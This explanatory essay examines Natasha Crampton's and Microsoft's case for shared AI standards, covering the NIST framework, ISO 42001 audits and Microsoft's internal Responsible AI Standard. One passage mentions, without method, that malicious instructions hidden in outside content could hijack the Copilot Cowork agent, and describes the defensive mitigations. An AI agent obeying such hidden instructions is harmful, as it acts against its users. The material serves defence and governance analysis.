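# Natasha Crampton on international AI standards and interoperable governance

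## Crampton's role and the standards she relies on

Natasha Crampton is a lawyer and Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer. She has held the post since 2019, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's conference biography, *Natasha Crampton*, and still held it in July 2026, when she spoke to Euronews for *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026). She leads the company's Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's internal rules for AI and takes part in public debate about new laws and standards. According to her profile in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, she earned degrees in law and commerce from the University of Auckland, practised copyright, privacy and internet safety law at firms in Australia and New Zealand, and spent seven years helping Microsoft's highly regulated customers in those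 countries move to the cloud before becoming lead counsel to Aether, Microsoft's advisory committee on responsible AI. She also served on the UN advisory body, which the Secretary-General convened for 12 months from October 2023. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, its 39 members served in a personal capacity, so Crampton did not represent Microsoft.

Crampton argues that governments should govern AI through shared technical standards, and that national rules should be compatible enough for a company's safeguards and evidence to count in many countries. Microsoft's company blog lists posts on AI governance that she wrote alone and with Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. Microsoft also publishes unsigned text on the subject, which gives the company's position but not necessarily in her wording. How far her argument holds depends on details such as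 what a standard is and what an auditor's certificate proves.

### Guidance, standards and law

Discussions of AI governance often run together four kinds of document that have very different force.

| Kind of document | Example | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | The AI Risk Management Framework (the "NIST framework") | A public agency, here the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No penalty |
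| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 ("ISO 42001") | Committees of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, whose members are national bodies | No legal penalty, but no certificate to show customers |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard that the EU's Official Journal cites in support of the AI Act | European standards organisations, at the European Commission's request | No penalty for that alone, but the company must show in some other way that it complies with the law |
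| Law | The EU AI Act | Legislatures | Fines, or an order to take the product off the market |

A standard differs from guidance in how it is adopted. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a 2026 NIST presentation, follows ISO in defining a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. NIST distinguishes its own voluntary guidelines from standards in this sense. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, despite its name, is not one either, because it is the company's internal rulebook.

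Some ISO documents do not lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC 42005, for example, is a method for assessing how an individual AI system affects people and society. Companies can follow it internally, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) classes it as guidance with no route to formal certification. ISO 42001, by contrast, contains requirements that an outside auditor can check an organisation against.

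Confusing a certifiable standard with a harmonised one is the more serious mistake. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of EU law. A company that follows ISO 42001 gains no such presumption under the AI Act, because it is an international standard, not a harmonised one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. European committees are working on adopting the text. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, lists the European version at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft, and projects publication for January 2028. Even then, the presumption would arise only if the Official Journal cited the document.

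Contracts can give a voluntary standard some of the force of law. If a bank makes ISO 42001 certification a condition of buying software, a supplier that lets its certificate lapse may be in breach of contract, although no regulator will fine it.

### The NIST framework

Congress directed NIST to produce the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST, which is not a regulator, released it in January 2023 after workshops, a public request for information and several drafts. Elham Tabassi's testimony to Congress later that year, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, described it as a voluntary framework for organisations of any size or sector. The framework lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias. It then sets out outcomes for organisations to reach,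 and a companion Playbook suggests ways to reach them.

The framework groups these outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies and lines of responsibility. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would keep an inventory of its AI systems, so that somebody knows the ranking tool exists and which manager is responsible for it. Map covers context. The company would record what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, including applicants who never see it.

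Under Measure, the company tests the tool against the risks it has mapped and records the results. For instance, it might compare how often the software recommends men and women. Under Manage, it acts on what it found. A typical task is to give a named person the authority and technical means to switch the tool off if it behaves in ways that do not fit its intended use. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, and a company is supposed to return to all of them as the product changes.

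The framework sets no pass mark. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and does not certify anyone. Two companies can truthfully report that they follow the framework even if one has tested its product thoroughly and the other has done very little, so a customer or regulator has to ask for evidence of what each has done.

### What ISO 42001 requires

ISO 42001 solves part of that problem, because a company can ask an outsider to check its work. It is a management system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation sets policies and objectives and runs the processes to achieve them. ISO/IEC (2023) built it on the same template as other management system standards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* names two of them, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company already certified to either one will find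 the clause numbers and much of the wording familiar.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the company to set the scope of its AI management system and identify the laws, contracts and outside expectations that affect it. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and assigns responsibilities. Clause 6 contains most of the substantive requirements. The company sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its AI systems against them and considers the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It also needs a process for assessing how each system affects people. Clauses 7 and 8 cover staff competence, records and daily operation. Clause 9 requires internal audits and a management review, and clause 10 requires the company to correct failures and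 keep improving.

Annex A adds a reference list of controls, which are measures for changing a risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 of them under nine objectives. As *LAAF* (2026) summarises them, they cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, transparency and third-party relations. The company decides which controls its risks call for, and these need not include all 38. It compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary, and can add controls of its own. It records each inclusion and exclusion, with a reason, in a "statement of applicability". A designated manager then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

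The two documents are fairly easy to use together. A note to clause 4 of ISO 42001 refers readers to the NIST framework for the roles of different parties in an AI system's life. NIST has also published crosswalks, tables that match items in its framework to related items in other documents.

### How an audit works

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or approve the firms that do, as ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. Commercial certification bodies carry out the audits. A national accreditation body may check a certifier's competence, but accreditation is optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. A buyer who sees an ISO 42001 certificate therefore has reason to ask whether the certifier is accredited, and by whom.

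The audit normally has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor assesses whether the company is ready for the full examination. In stage 2, the auditor tests whether the management system meets the standard in practice, usually by sampling. Under the procedure of the certifier DEKRA, as described in TCNJ's *The Audit Process*, the auditor selects representative processes rather than inspecting every one. Smaller surveillance audits follow after about one and two years, and the company must be recertified after three, according to Bureau Veritas' *The certification process*.

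At the job-applicant company, a stage 2 auditor might pick the bias-testing procedure, ask for the records of the last few tests, interview the staff who ran them and check that the manager named in the procedure signed off on the results. If the company skipped a test that its own procedure requires, the auditor records a nonconformity and the company must correct it.

Since July 2025, a separate standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), has set extra rules for auditors. A certifier may not sell its certification clients consulting on AI management systems or perform their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus at least one year of work on AI. If a client declares that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show, the certifier must decide whether it can audit adequately without that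 material. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants suitable access.

These rules are sensible, but accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin. ISO/IEC 42006 allows for the shortage of experienced people. For up to two years after the year of its publication, someone can qualify to lead an audit team with three information-security audits instead of three ISO 42001 audits.

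### What a certificate proves

A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a working process for finding and treating AI risks, not that a particular model is safe, fair or lawful. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI that controls physical machinery, where an ISO 42001 audit assesses the organisation's conformity and does not certify the safety or security of the deployed system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

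The standard lets a company limit its certificate to one division or product line and set its own criteria for acceptable risk within that scope. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool recommends women somewhat less often than men. If the company tested for this, found the gap within the limits it had set and had the right manager accept the remaining risk, the auditor could find the process in order while the gap persisted. A court or regulator would decide whether the gap breaches discrimination law. A note to the standard's definition of a control also states that controls may not always have the intended effect.

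To prevent the most obvious misuse, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it rests on and to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A company may advertise that it holds the certificate, but it may not label its chatbot "ISO 42001 certified".

The certificate is still useful. Once an outsider has checked how a company assigns responsibility and keeps test records, a regulator can spend more time on the tests themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a product-certification scheme to draw on the management-system certificate to avoid duplicate checks, though somebody still has to examine the product.

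### Interoperable rules

Microsoft's staff profile *Amanda Craig Deckard* describes the public policy team in Crampton's office as advancing "effective and interoperable policies". Regulatory interoperability means that different countries' rules are compatible, so work done to meet one country's rules helps to meet another's. The rules can still differ, and each government keeps its own regulator and power to decide.

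Identical rules go further. The AI Act applies across the EU's member states, so a company that moves from France to Spain faces the same obligations. Shared standards can have a similar effect even when national laws are quite different. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) is the Australian adoption of ISO 42001, so companies in Sydney and Seattle can prepare for the same audit.

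Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own procedure but agrees to accept the other's result. Accreditation already works this way. According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024), accreditation bodies that sign a multilateral arrangement agree to be evaluated by their peers, and in return certificates issued under one signatory are accepted worldwide. (IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and a notice on its *What is certification?* (2021) directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.) The arrangement concerns the competence of certifiers and does not oblige any government to treat a certificate as proof of compliance with its AI law.

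If the company sold its applicant-ranking tool in New York City, the EU and the UK, different rules would apply in each place. New York City law requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses such a tool, and the auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires the developer to manage risks, document the system and complete a conformity assessment. In the UK, employers who use the tool must comply with the Equality Act and data protection law, and will want evidence from the supplier that the tool does not discriminate unlawfully.

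Under identical rules, the company would prepare one file and send it to all three places. Under mutual recognition, it would complete, say, the EU assessment, and the authorities in New York and London would accept the result. Under interoperability, which requires less of governments, the company would describe the tool's purpose once, run one well-designed set of bias tests and reuse the records in three separate procedures, each with its own legal threshold.

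The savings depend on seemingly minor details. If New York's auditor needs results by American racial categories and British employers need them by British ones, the company may have to collect new data and repeat the tests. A common standard for measuring selection rates could remove that duplication, but not New York's demand for an independent auditor, which is a political choice about whom to trust.

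## The case for shared standards and the case against relying on them

A shared way of measuring selection rates is a small example of what Crampton wants for AI in general. The fullest statement of her position is Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a book that grew out of an October 2023 workshop with experts on international institutions. Smith and Crampton signed only the foreword. The first chapter, with the detailed proposals, is unsigned, and outside experts wrote the case studies. Smith and Crampton also endorsed the book's framework of three layers, three outcomes and four functions in an accompanying blog post, *Global governance* (May 2024). The framework is therefore Crampton's as well as Microsoft's, but the detailed proposals are attributable only to the company.

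### From shared standards to compatible rules

The framework has three layers, starting with industry standards. Private companies are pioneering AI, so Microsoft expects them to supply much of the practical knowledge about safeguards, with academics and civil society contributing research. National regulation builds on those standards, either for one sector, such as health, or across the economy. International governance also builds on them and handles problems that cross borders, such as when someone in one country misuses a system to attack people in another.

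Smith and Crampton want the international layer to provide joint management of the most severe risks, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons, along with regulatory interoperability and "inclusive progress", meaning broad access to AI's benefits. Their main lesson from the workshop was that governments should focus less on which existing institution to copy and more on which functions AI governance needs.

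| Function | Institutions that perform something similar | Outcomes it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and manage global risks | Financial Stability Board, International Atomic Energy Agency | Management of severe risks |
| Set common standards and help countries apply them consistently | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Basel Committee, Financial Action Task Force | Mainly interoperability and management of severe risks |
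| Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | All three |
| Widen access to computing, models and skills | CERN, International Atomic Energy Agency | Mainly inclusive progress |

Governments seeking interoperable rules first agree on general principles and codes of conduct, but countries that share a principle can still diverge when they write the details. Microsoft gives the example of the amount of computation that brings a model under special scrutiny. In 2024 the US required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU set its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded only the EU threshold.

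Common standards are supposed to fill in such details before countries settle them differently. They would define terms, describe tests and specify the documents a company should produce, so that several regulators could work from the same evidence. Governments could then adopt mutual recognition, which the EU already practises with some countries for machinery and medical devices. Everyone would revise the standards as the technology changed. Microsoft argues that countries should start early, because writing national rules around common reference points is easier than refitting them to a global approach later.

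The case for shared standards is stronger for evidence than for thresholds. Two governments can agree on how to count a model's training operations and still set different thresholds. Microsoft hopes that joint research by national AI safety institutes will narrow such differences, but research cannot determine how much risk a government should accept.

Crampton had asked for something similar under her own name a few months earlier. In her letter of 2 February 2024, which introduces Microsoft's response to a NIST request for information (Microsoft, 2024), she urged NIST to develop more detailed guidance, to say which gaps it would fill itself, and to foster convergence on practices among industry, civil society, the US government and international partners. In the unsigned comments attached to the letter, Microsoft supports ISO 42001 and asks NIST to use international standards where possible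 instead of writing national ones. It also asks NIST to value a diversity of standards bodies, including industry consortia. That last request is in tension with the call for convergence, since more bodies usually produce more documents to reconcile.

### The civil aviation comparison

Aviation is the clearest example in Microsoft's book of standards that countries set together and enforce at home. In 1944, 52 countries met to negotiate the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, which now has 193 members. In the book's chapter on ICAO, the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how a safety standard goes from committee to use at an airport.

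ICAO's governing council refers a problem to a commission with 17 specialist panels, where industry experts work out the technical details. Two thirds of the 36-member council must adopt the resulting standard, which then takes effect unless a majority of member states object within three months. Each country writes the standard into its own law. A country may notify ICAO that it will deviate, but others may eventually withhold approval from its airlines.

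ICAO audits governments, not airlines. It examines each country's aviation laws and publishes any serious safety concerns. It cannot impose penalties, but countries with large markets do. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded from its own audit that Mexico did not comply with ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US services but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The restrictions lasted until September 2023.

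Microsoft proposes a similar system for the most capable AI models. A network of AI safety institutes would develop the standards, and each developer would answer to its home government. Other governments could recognise that government's approval, or the approval of an accredited assessor. Cloud companies would need a licence to supply the computing power and would have to check that their customers had been through the approval process.

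Expert drafting and national enforcement could carry over to AI fairly easily, but the Chicago Convention is harder to replace. Under that treaty, a country is expected to apply a new standard unless it gives notice otherwise, and no treaty gives an AI standards body that power. ICAO's audits of national regulators also have no close counterpart in AI. An ISO 42001 auditor examines a company, but a government that accepts another country's approval of a model also needs to know whether that country's regulator is competent.

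Enforcement also differs between aviation and AI. An aircraft has to land, and airport authorities can turn it away. A government can bar an AI company from its market, but that does little to stop people from downloading a model the company has published.

Smith and Crampton acknowledge in the foreword that treaties were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War, and they expect AI governance to rely on a mixture of formal and informal bodies. The political scientist Julia Morse gives this view some support in her chapter. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no legal status, yet its recommendations have spread to 200 economies. Since 2010 it has published lists of countries that fall short, and foreign banks often impose higher costs and delays on clients from those countries. A standards body can therefore be effective without a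 treaty if somebody else has a reason to penalise those who ignore it. In AI, governments with large markets are the most plausible source of such penalties.

Even in aviation, which has a treaty, countries have set their own rules where their interests diverge. The US imposes its own security screening on foreign airlines, and the EU applied its own emissions scheme to them when it lost patience with ICAO. Aviation safety is an unusually favourable case for shared standards, because no government wants planes to crash and crashes are obvious to everyone.

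### Measuring risk the same way

Another argument for common standards is that they make risk measurements comparable. "We cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently," according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*, a September 2026 post on the company blog. For example, one developer might report that 2% of attempts to get around its chatbot's safeguards succeed, and another might report 5%. If they used different attacks, a customer cannot tell which product is safer. Microsoft is working with MLCommons, an engineering consortium, to expand a set of tests called AILuminate to cover resistance to such attacks, performance in different languages, and psychological and social risks in conversation.

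Amanda Craig, who leads public policy in Crampton's office, extended the argument at a summit in India in February 2026. She said people had called the measurement of AI risk "nascent" for years without a shared way to judge whether it still was, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026).

The comments attached to Crampton's 2024 letter show how difficult this will be. Microsoft conceded that the field lacked widely recognised methods for proving that a test measures what it is supposed to, and it found a single standard set of metrics "challenging to envision". For example, a system that summarises sales tables and one that summarises emails could face the same risk, such as malicious instructions hidden in the material, but no single input would work for both. A test written for one would mostly produce error messages from the other.

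A shared test could therefore make companies comparable on the wrong thing. In 2024, Microsoft proposed agreeing first on what makes a measuring tool valid and reliable, and advancing an international standard for those criteria. This is compatible with the 2026 argument but offers less, because two companies could both use sound tests and still produce results that a buyer cannot compare.

### What committees can standardise, and when

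Roberts and Ziosi, two researchers at Oxford, make the most detailed challenge to relying on standards in their 2025 paper *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They drew on 50 interviews with standards experts to ask what committees should standardise for advanced AI, when, and which bodies should do it. They focused on bias in large language models and did not present that case as representative of every AI risk. The interviewees thought that ISO and similar bodies had strong reputations, sound procedures and wide international membership, but were much less confident that these bodies could keep up with AI.

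An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Developers update language models far more often, and the science may not be settled enough for a committee to reach consensus. For example, researchers have spent years studying bias in systems that sort people into categories, where they can count who gets an interview. It is less clear what they should count when a language model can write about almost anything. Faster procedures allow less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the process. Wider participation can slow the process, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions that a committee had nearly resolved.

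According to Digital Watch, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind complained at the 2026 summit that regulation already referred to standards that did not yet exist.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should keep to established, or "trailing-edge," problems and write management and process standards for them. Safety institutes and industry consortia move faster, so they should produce the detailed tests for "leading-edge" problems. The two groups should work together so that a general standard can refer to a current test.

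Microsoft largely accepts the point about timing. In the first chapter of its book, it concedes that consensus takes a long time and recommends other reference points in the meantime, such as best-practice guidance, which could later feed into formal standards. This is close to what Roberts and Ziosi propose, and it is a reasonable answer for a company that wants to know what to do next year, but it is a less satisfactory way to make rules compatible. The interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents, and if governments choose different interim guidance, companies will again face different demands.

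Besides speed, adoption is an obstacle. Companies adopt some standards because their products fail without them. A train cannot run on track of the wrong gauge, and a phone that doesn't follow telecoms standards cannot connect. A chatbot works without meeting any safety standard, so its developer needs some other reason to adopt one. In some industries, a few dominant buyers provide that reason by requiring certificates from their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because so many industries use the same models that no small group of customers has enough power. They found that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, with ISO 42001 among the exceptions.

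Crampton's framework addresses this by including regulation as its second layer. But her case then depends on legislatures being willing to give standards legal weight. Voluntary adoption alone would probably not produce the common practice she wants.

### Values and influence

A technical standard on bias can also settle a political question. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. The applicant-ranking tool described earlier, with its ratio of 0.75, would fall below that threshold. One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that deploying a system that followed a standard based on the US rule would be illegal in the UK. An international committee therefore has to choose one country's approach or leave the threshold out.

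Standards committees tend to leave out value judgments. One ISO/IEC report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains the drawback of this approach. A standard without thresholds stays useful for longer, but complying with it, like holding an ISO 42001 certificate, does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. NTIA concluded that governments need separate legal requirements to set those thresholds.

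Microsoft partly answers this objection by recognising in its 2024 comments that acceptable performance depends on context, and the three layers leave legislatures free to set their own limits. Yet Microsoft also wants regulation to build on standards, and a committee that decides which groups to compare or which errors to count has already made some of the legislature's choices. Neither the book's first chapter nor the 2024 comments on standards explains how a committee should recognise such choices and return them to the legislature.

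So it matters who sits on the committees. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that "those spending 80 hours a week" on standards with Big Tech's money face civil society experts who struggle to find five. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, but some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Members from poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain. Even reading the standards is expensive. NTIA calculated that access to the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards mentioned in its public consultation would cost more than $1,700.

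Large technology companies have approached standards differently. The interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, although by February 2026 it had appointed a head of AI standards and obtained ISO 42001 certification.

Microsoft defends industry's role by saying that private companies are developing the technology, and it asks NIST to consult academics and civil society as well. At the Indian summit, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip company Qualcomm made the better argument that a start-up that cannot afford to design its own risk management system can adopt a published one. But this does not help small companies influence the standards. Neither Crampton's letter nor Microsoft's chapter, comments on standards or 2026 post addresses the complaint about unequal staff time or the placing of experts on several committees. Roberts and Ziosi recommend sustained grants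 for academics and for participants from the Global South, which would at least narrow the gap.

### Commercial interest and missing evidence

Microsoft sells similar AI products in many countries, so it saves money whenever one set of tests and documents satisfies several regulators. Microsoft is fairly open about this. The first chapter argues that compatible rules let global organisations spend less on redundant obligations and more on safety, though it gives no evidence that companies would spend the savings that way. Other business groups make much the same case, including the International Chamber of Commerce, whose paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) promotes "market-driven" standards as a way to reduce duplication.

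The chapter adds that small companies would benefit, citing BeeOdiversity, a Belgian start-up that uses AI to analyse pollen collected by bees. The company has advised farmers in Oregon, European water utilities and a brewer's operations in South Africa. The example shows that a small company can have customers on three continents, but not that conflicting AI rules have ever harmed BeeOdiversity.

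None of this makes the argument wrong. CEIMIA's *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), from a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, describes the same fragmentation and finds that it confuses public bodies as well as companies. Microsoft's licensing proposal would also bind Microsoft, a large cloud provider. A company that only wanted lighter regulation would be unlikely to propose it, although a licence could burden smaller competitors more.

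Governments are also giving more weight to the economic argument. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, observes that policymakers in the US, the EU, the UK and Australia increasingly emphasise productivity and innovation while still managing risk. If they adopt standards partly to save companies money, they will need a way to tell whether the standards also protect people.

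Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a paper for NIST, reported that there was no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals of innovation and trust. Most standards bodies do not track what happens after they publish. Simply comparing early adopters of a standard with other companies would mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, certified companies might have fewer accidents because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. Companies also follow several standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. A result from hiring software may also not hold for medical software.

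Microsoft's work on common measurement would help researchers compare outcomes, but it measures the risks of AI systems rather than the effects of standards. Neither the book's first chapter nor the 2026 post offers evidence that adopting an AI standard has reduced harm. AI products usually reach the market before the relevant standards do, and Lane suggests taking advantage of this. Researchers could record how companies in a sector perform now and compare that with their performance after a standard appears, while controlling for other changes. Researchers could start collecting data immediately for standards that committees are still drafting.

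## How Microsoft matches its internal rules to the NIST framework and ISO 42001

Crampton's argument implies that a company with one well-run internal programme should be able to use the evidence it produces for several frameworks. Microsoft has been building such a programme since 2019. Neither the NIST framework nor ISO 42001 existed then, so the company has had to match its own rules to both.

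### The Responsible AI Standard from 2019 to 2026

In 2018, Microsoft adopted six AI principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. Its Responsible AI Standard turns them into requirements for product teams. Microsoft introduced the first version internally in autumn 2019. A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts then spent a year writing the second, which Microsoft published in June 2022. Microsoft (2022) explained the changes in a blog post. *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the post to Crampton.

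Some of the changes came from failures. In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough variety in how people speak. In the Standard, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to identify groups that a product might serve badly, set a limit on the difference in performance between groups, test against it and tell customers about any remaining gaps. Each team sets its own limit, much as a company sets its own risk criteria under ISO 42001.

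The 2022 text also requires an impact assessment for every AI system. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year. If a system could seriously affect people, the team reports it to Crampton's office as a "Sensitive Use". Microsoft's current criteria for this category are a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. The applicant-ranking tool would presumably meet the first criterion.

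In June 2023, Brad Smith wrote in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that Microsoft had committed to implementing the NIST framework and would implement relevant international standards as they appeared. He expected ISO 42001 that autumn, and he suggested that public buyers in the EU require suppliers of high-risk AI to prove through outside audits that they follow such standards. He also wanted an AI system certified as safe in one jurisdiction to qualify as safe in another. ISO 42001 cannot do that, because its auditors certify how a company manages AI rather than individual systems. Smith alone signed the post, so the pledge is Microsoft's rather than Crampton's.

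The 2022 text soon proved inadequate for generative AI, so Microsoft added requirements for it in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued separate guidance on products that remember past conversations, operate a computer for the user or act with little supervision. In February 2025 it published a Frontier Governance Framework for models that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped re-engineer the Standard, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the result. Crampton presents the new version in her signed foreword as a way to respond faster as AI changes, but the detailed description is unsigned.

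### How the new version works

The Standard now has two main chapters. The Developer Chapter applies to AI that Microsoft builds, including products made for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, for its own staff or on its websites and in its products. Microsoft knows less about how a supplier built its application, so the team starts with the supplier's documentation. It then assesses the risks of the planned use, monitors the application after launch and tells users about its limits.

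The Developer Chapter separates models, platform services and applications. For example, MAI-Thinking-1 is a general-purpose model, Foundry Agent Service is a platform on which customers build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), and Microsoft 365 Copilot is an application that helps people with office work. Agents can appear in any of these layers, so Microsoft does not give them their own layer.

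Core requirements apply to everything in a layer, while scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. For example, a chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their personal problems must meet both the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires the team to stop the chatbot from behaving as if it were human, discourage emotional entanglement and add stronger safeguards for young people. The Frontier Governance Framework remains a separate document, but the Standard's requirements for models should lead teams to the same expectations.

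This modular design suits Microsoft, which faces many sets of rules, because the company can revise one scenario requirement when a law changes and leave the rest alone. To test the design, Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. In its account of the exercise, Microsoft does not name those laws or say where they conflicted. The review was broad, but readers cannot infer from it that a product meeting the Standard complies with any particular law.

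### NIST's four functions and a release review

Microsoft organises its risk management under NIST's functions of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It adds a stage called Release, in which central teams check before launch that the product team has dealt with the risks. Copilot Cowork, for example, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for its user, went through this process.

Because Cowork acts on people's behalf, it qualified for a Sensitive Uses review. Under Map, the reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. They identified risks such as malicious instructions hidden in outside content, which could hijack the agent. Under Measure, the product team tested how well Cowork resisted such attacks. Under Manage, the team limited Cowork to the data and permissions the user already had. The team also made Cowork ask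 for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had given permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

The release review has a counterpart in the NIST framework, whose Manage function includes a decision on whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. Microsoft makes that decision a separate stage and adds specialist reviewers for riskier products.

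From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in that time, bringing its total since 2019 to over 1,900. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom products for customers. To cope with the volume, Microsoft asks staff a few factual questions about each generative AI product, and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements.

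These figures measure workload. Microsoft does not report alongside them how many products its reviewers stopped, delayed or sent back, so it is hard to tell how demanding the reviews were.

### One task in three documents

Keeping an inventory of AI systems is a good test of how well the documents match, because it sounds like the same task everywhere.

The first core requirement in Microsoft's Developer Chapter is to "know" the technology, whether it is a model, a platform service or an application. The team works out what the product can do and how people will use it, because this determines which further requirements apply. Microsoft says this builds on the inventories of models and services it already keeps. Under the Deployer Chapter, teams also record an application's intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal AI asset registry.

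The corresponding NIST item is Govern 1.6, under which an organisation has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and resources those mechanisms according to its risk priorities. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook section on that function, describes an inventory as an organised database that may hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and contact names. Staff should be able to look up when a model was last updated or how many models the organisation is running. NIST suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory and including every system, or at least the high-risk ones. These are suggestions, and NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full.

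A crosswalk on NIST's website matches Govern 1.6 to five items in Annex B of ISO 42001: resource documentation (B.4.2), data resources (B.4.3), tooling resources (B.4.4), system and computing resources (B.4.5) and human resources (B.4.6). Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. It follows the final draft of the standard, but the published version has the same five headings. Speakers presented examples from the crosswalk at a September 2023 workshop held by NIST and INCITS, a US standards committee, before ISO published the standard (INCITS/NIST, 2023).

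| Document | What it asks for | What a company might record about the applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | "Know" the technology | It is an application that affects job prospects, so it needs a Sensitive Uses review |
| NIST framework, Govern 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems | An entry in a company-wide database, with a contact, documentation and the date of the last update |
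| ISO 42001, B.4.2 to B.4.6 | Documentation of resources | The data, software tools, computing power and staff skills that the tool depends on |

Microsoft's requirement to "know" a product matches both frameworks only loosely. It mainly involves classifying the product, and Microsoft places this work under Map, whereas NIST places the inventory under Govern. The ISO items concern what goes into a system and who works on it, and none is called an inventory of AI systems. A company could thoroughly document the data, servers and staff behind its applicant-ranking tool without knowing how many other AI systems it runs. A complete list of systems, with a contact for each, would not necessarily show much about the data behind them either.

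Clause 4.3 of ISO 42001, which covers the scope of the management system, would help close this gap, because a company can hardly set that scope without knowing what systems it has. The crosswalk matches this clause to Map 3.3, which covers the intended scope of an application, and leaves it out of the inventory row.

Some other rows match more closely, such as the one that pairs NIST's item on training staff with ISO's clause on competence. But the crosswalk pairs NIST's item on evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results with ISO's guidance on assessing a system's impact on individuals, groups and society. The company could write such an assessment of its ranking tool without comparing the selection rates of men and women.

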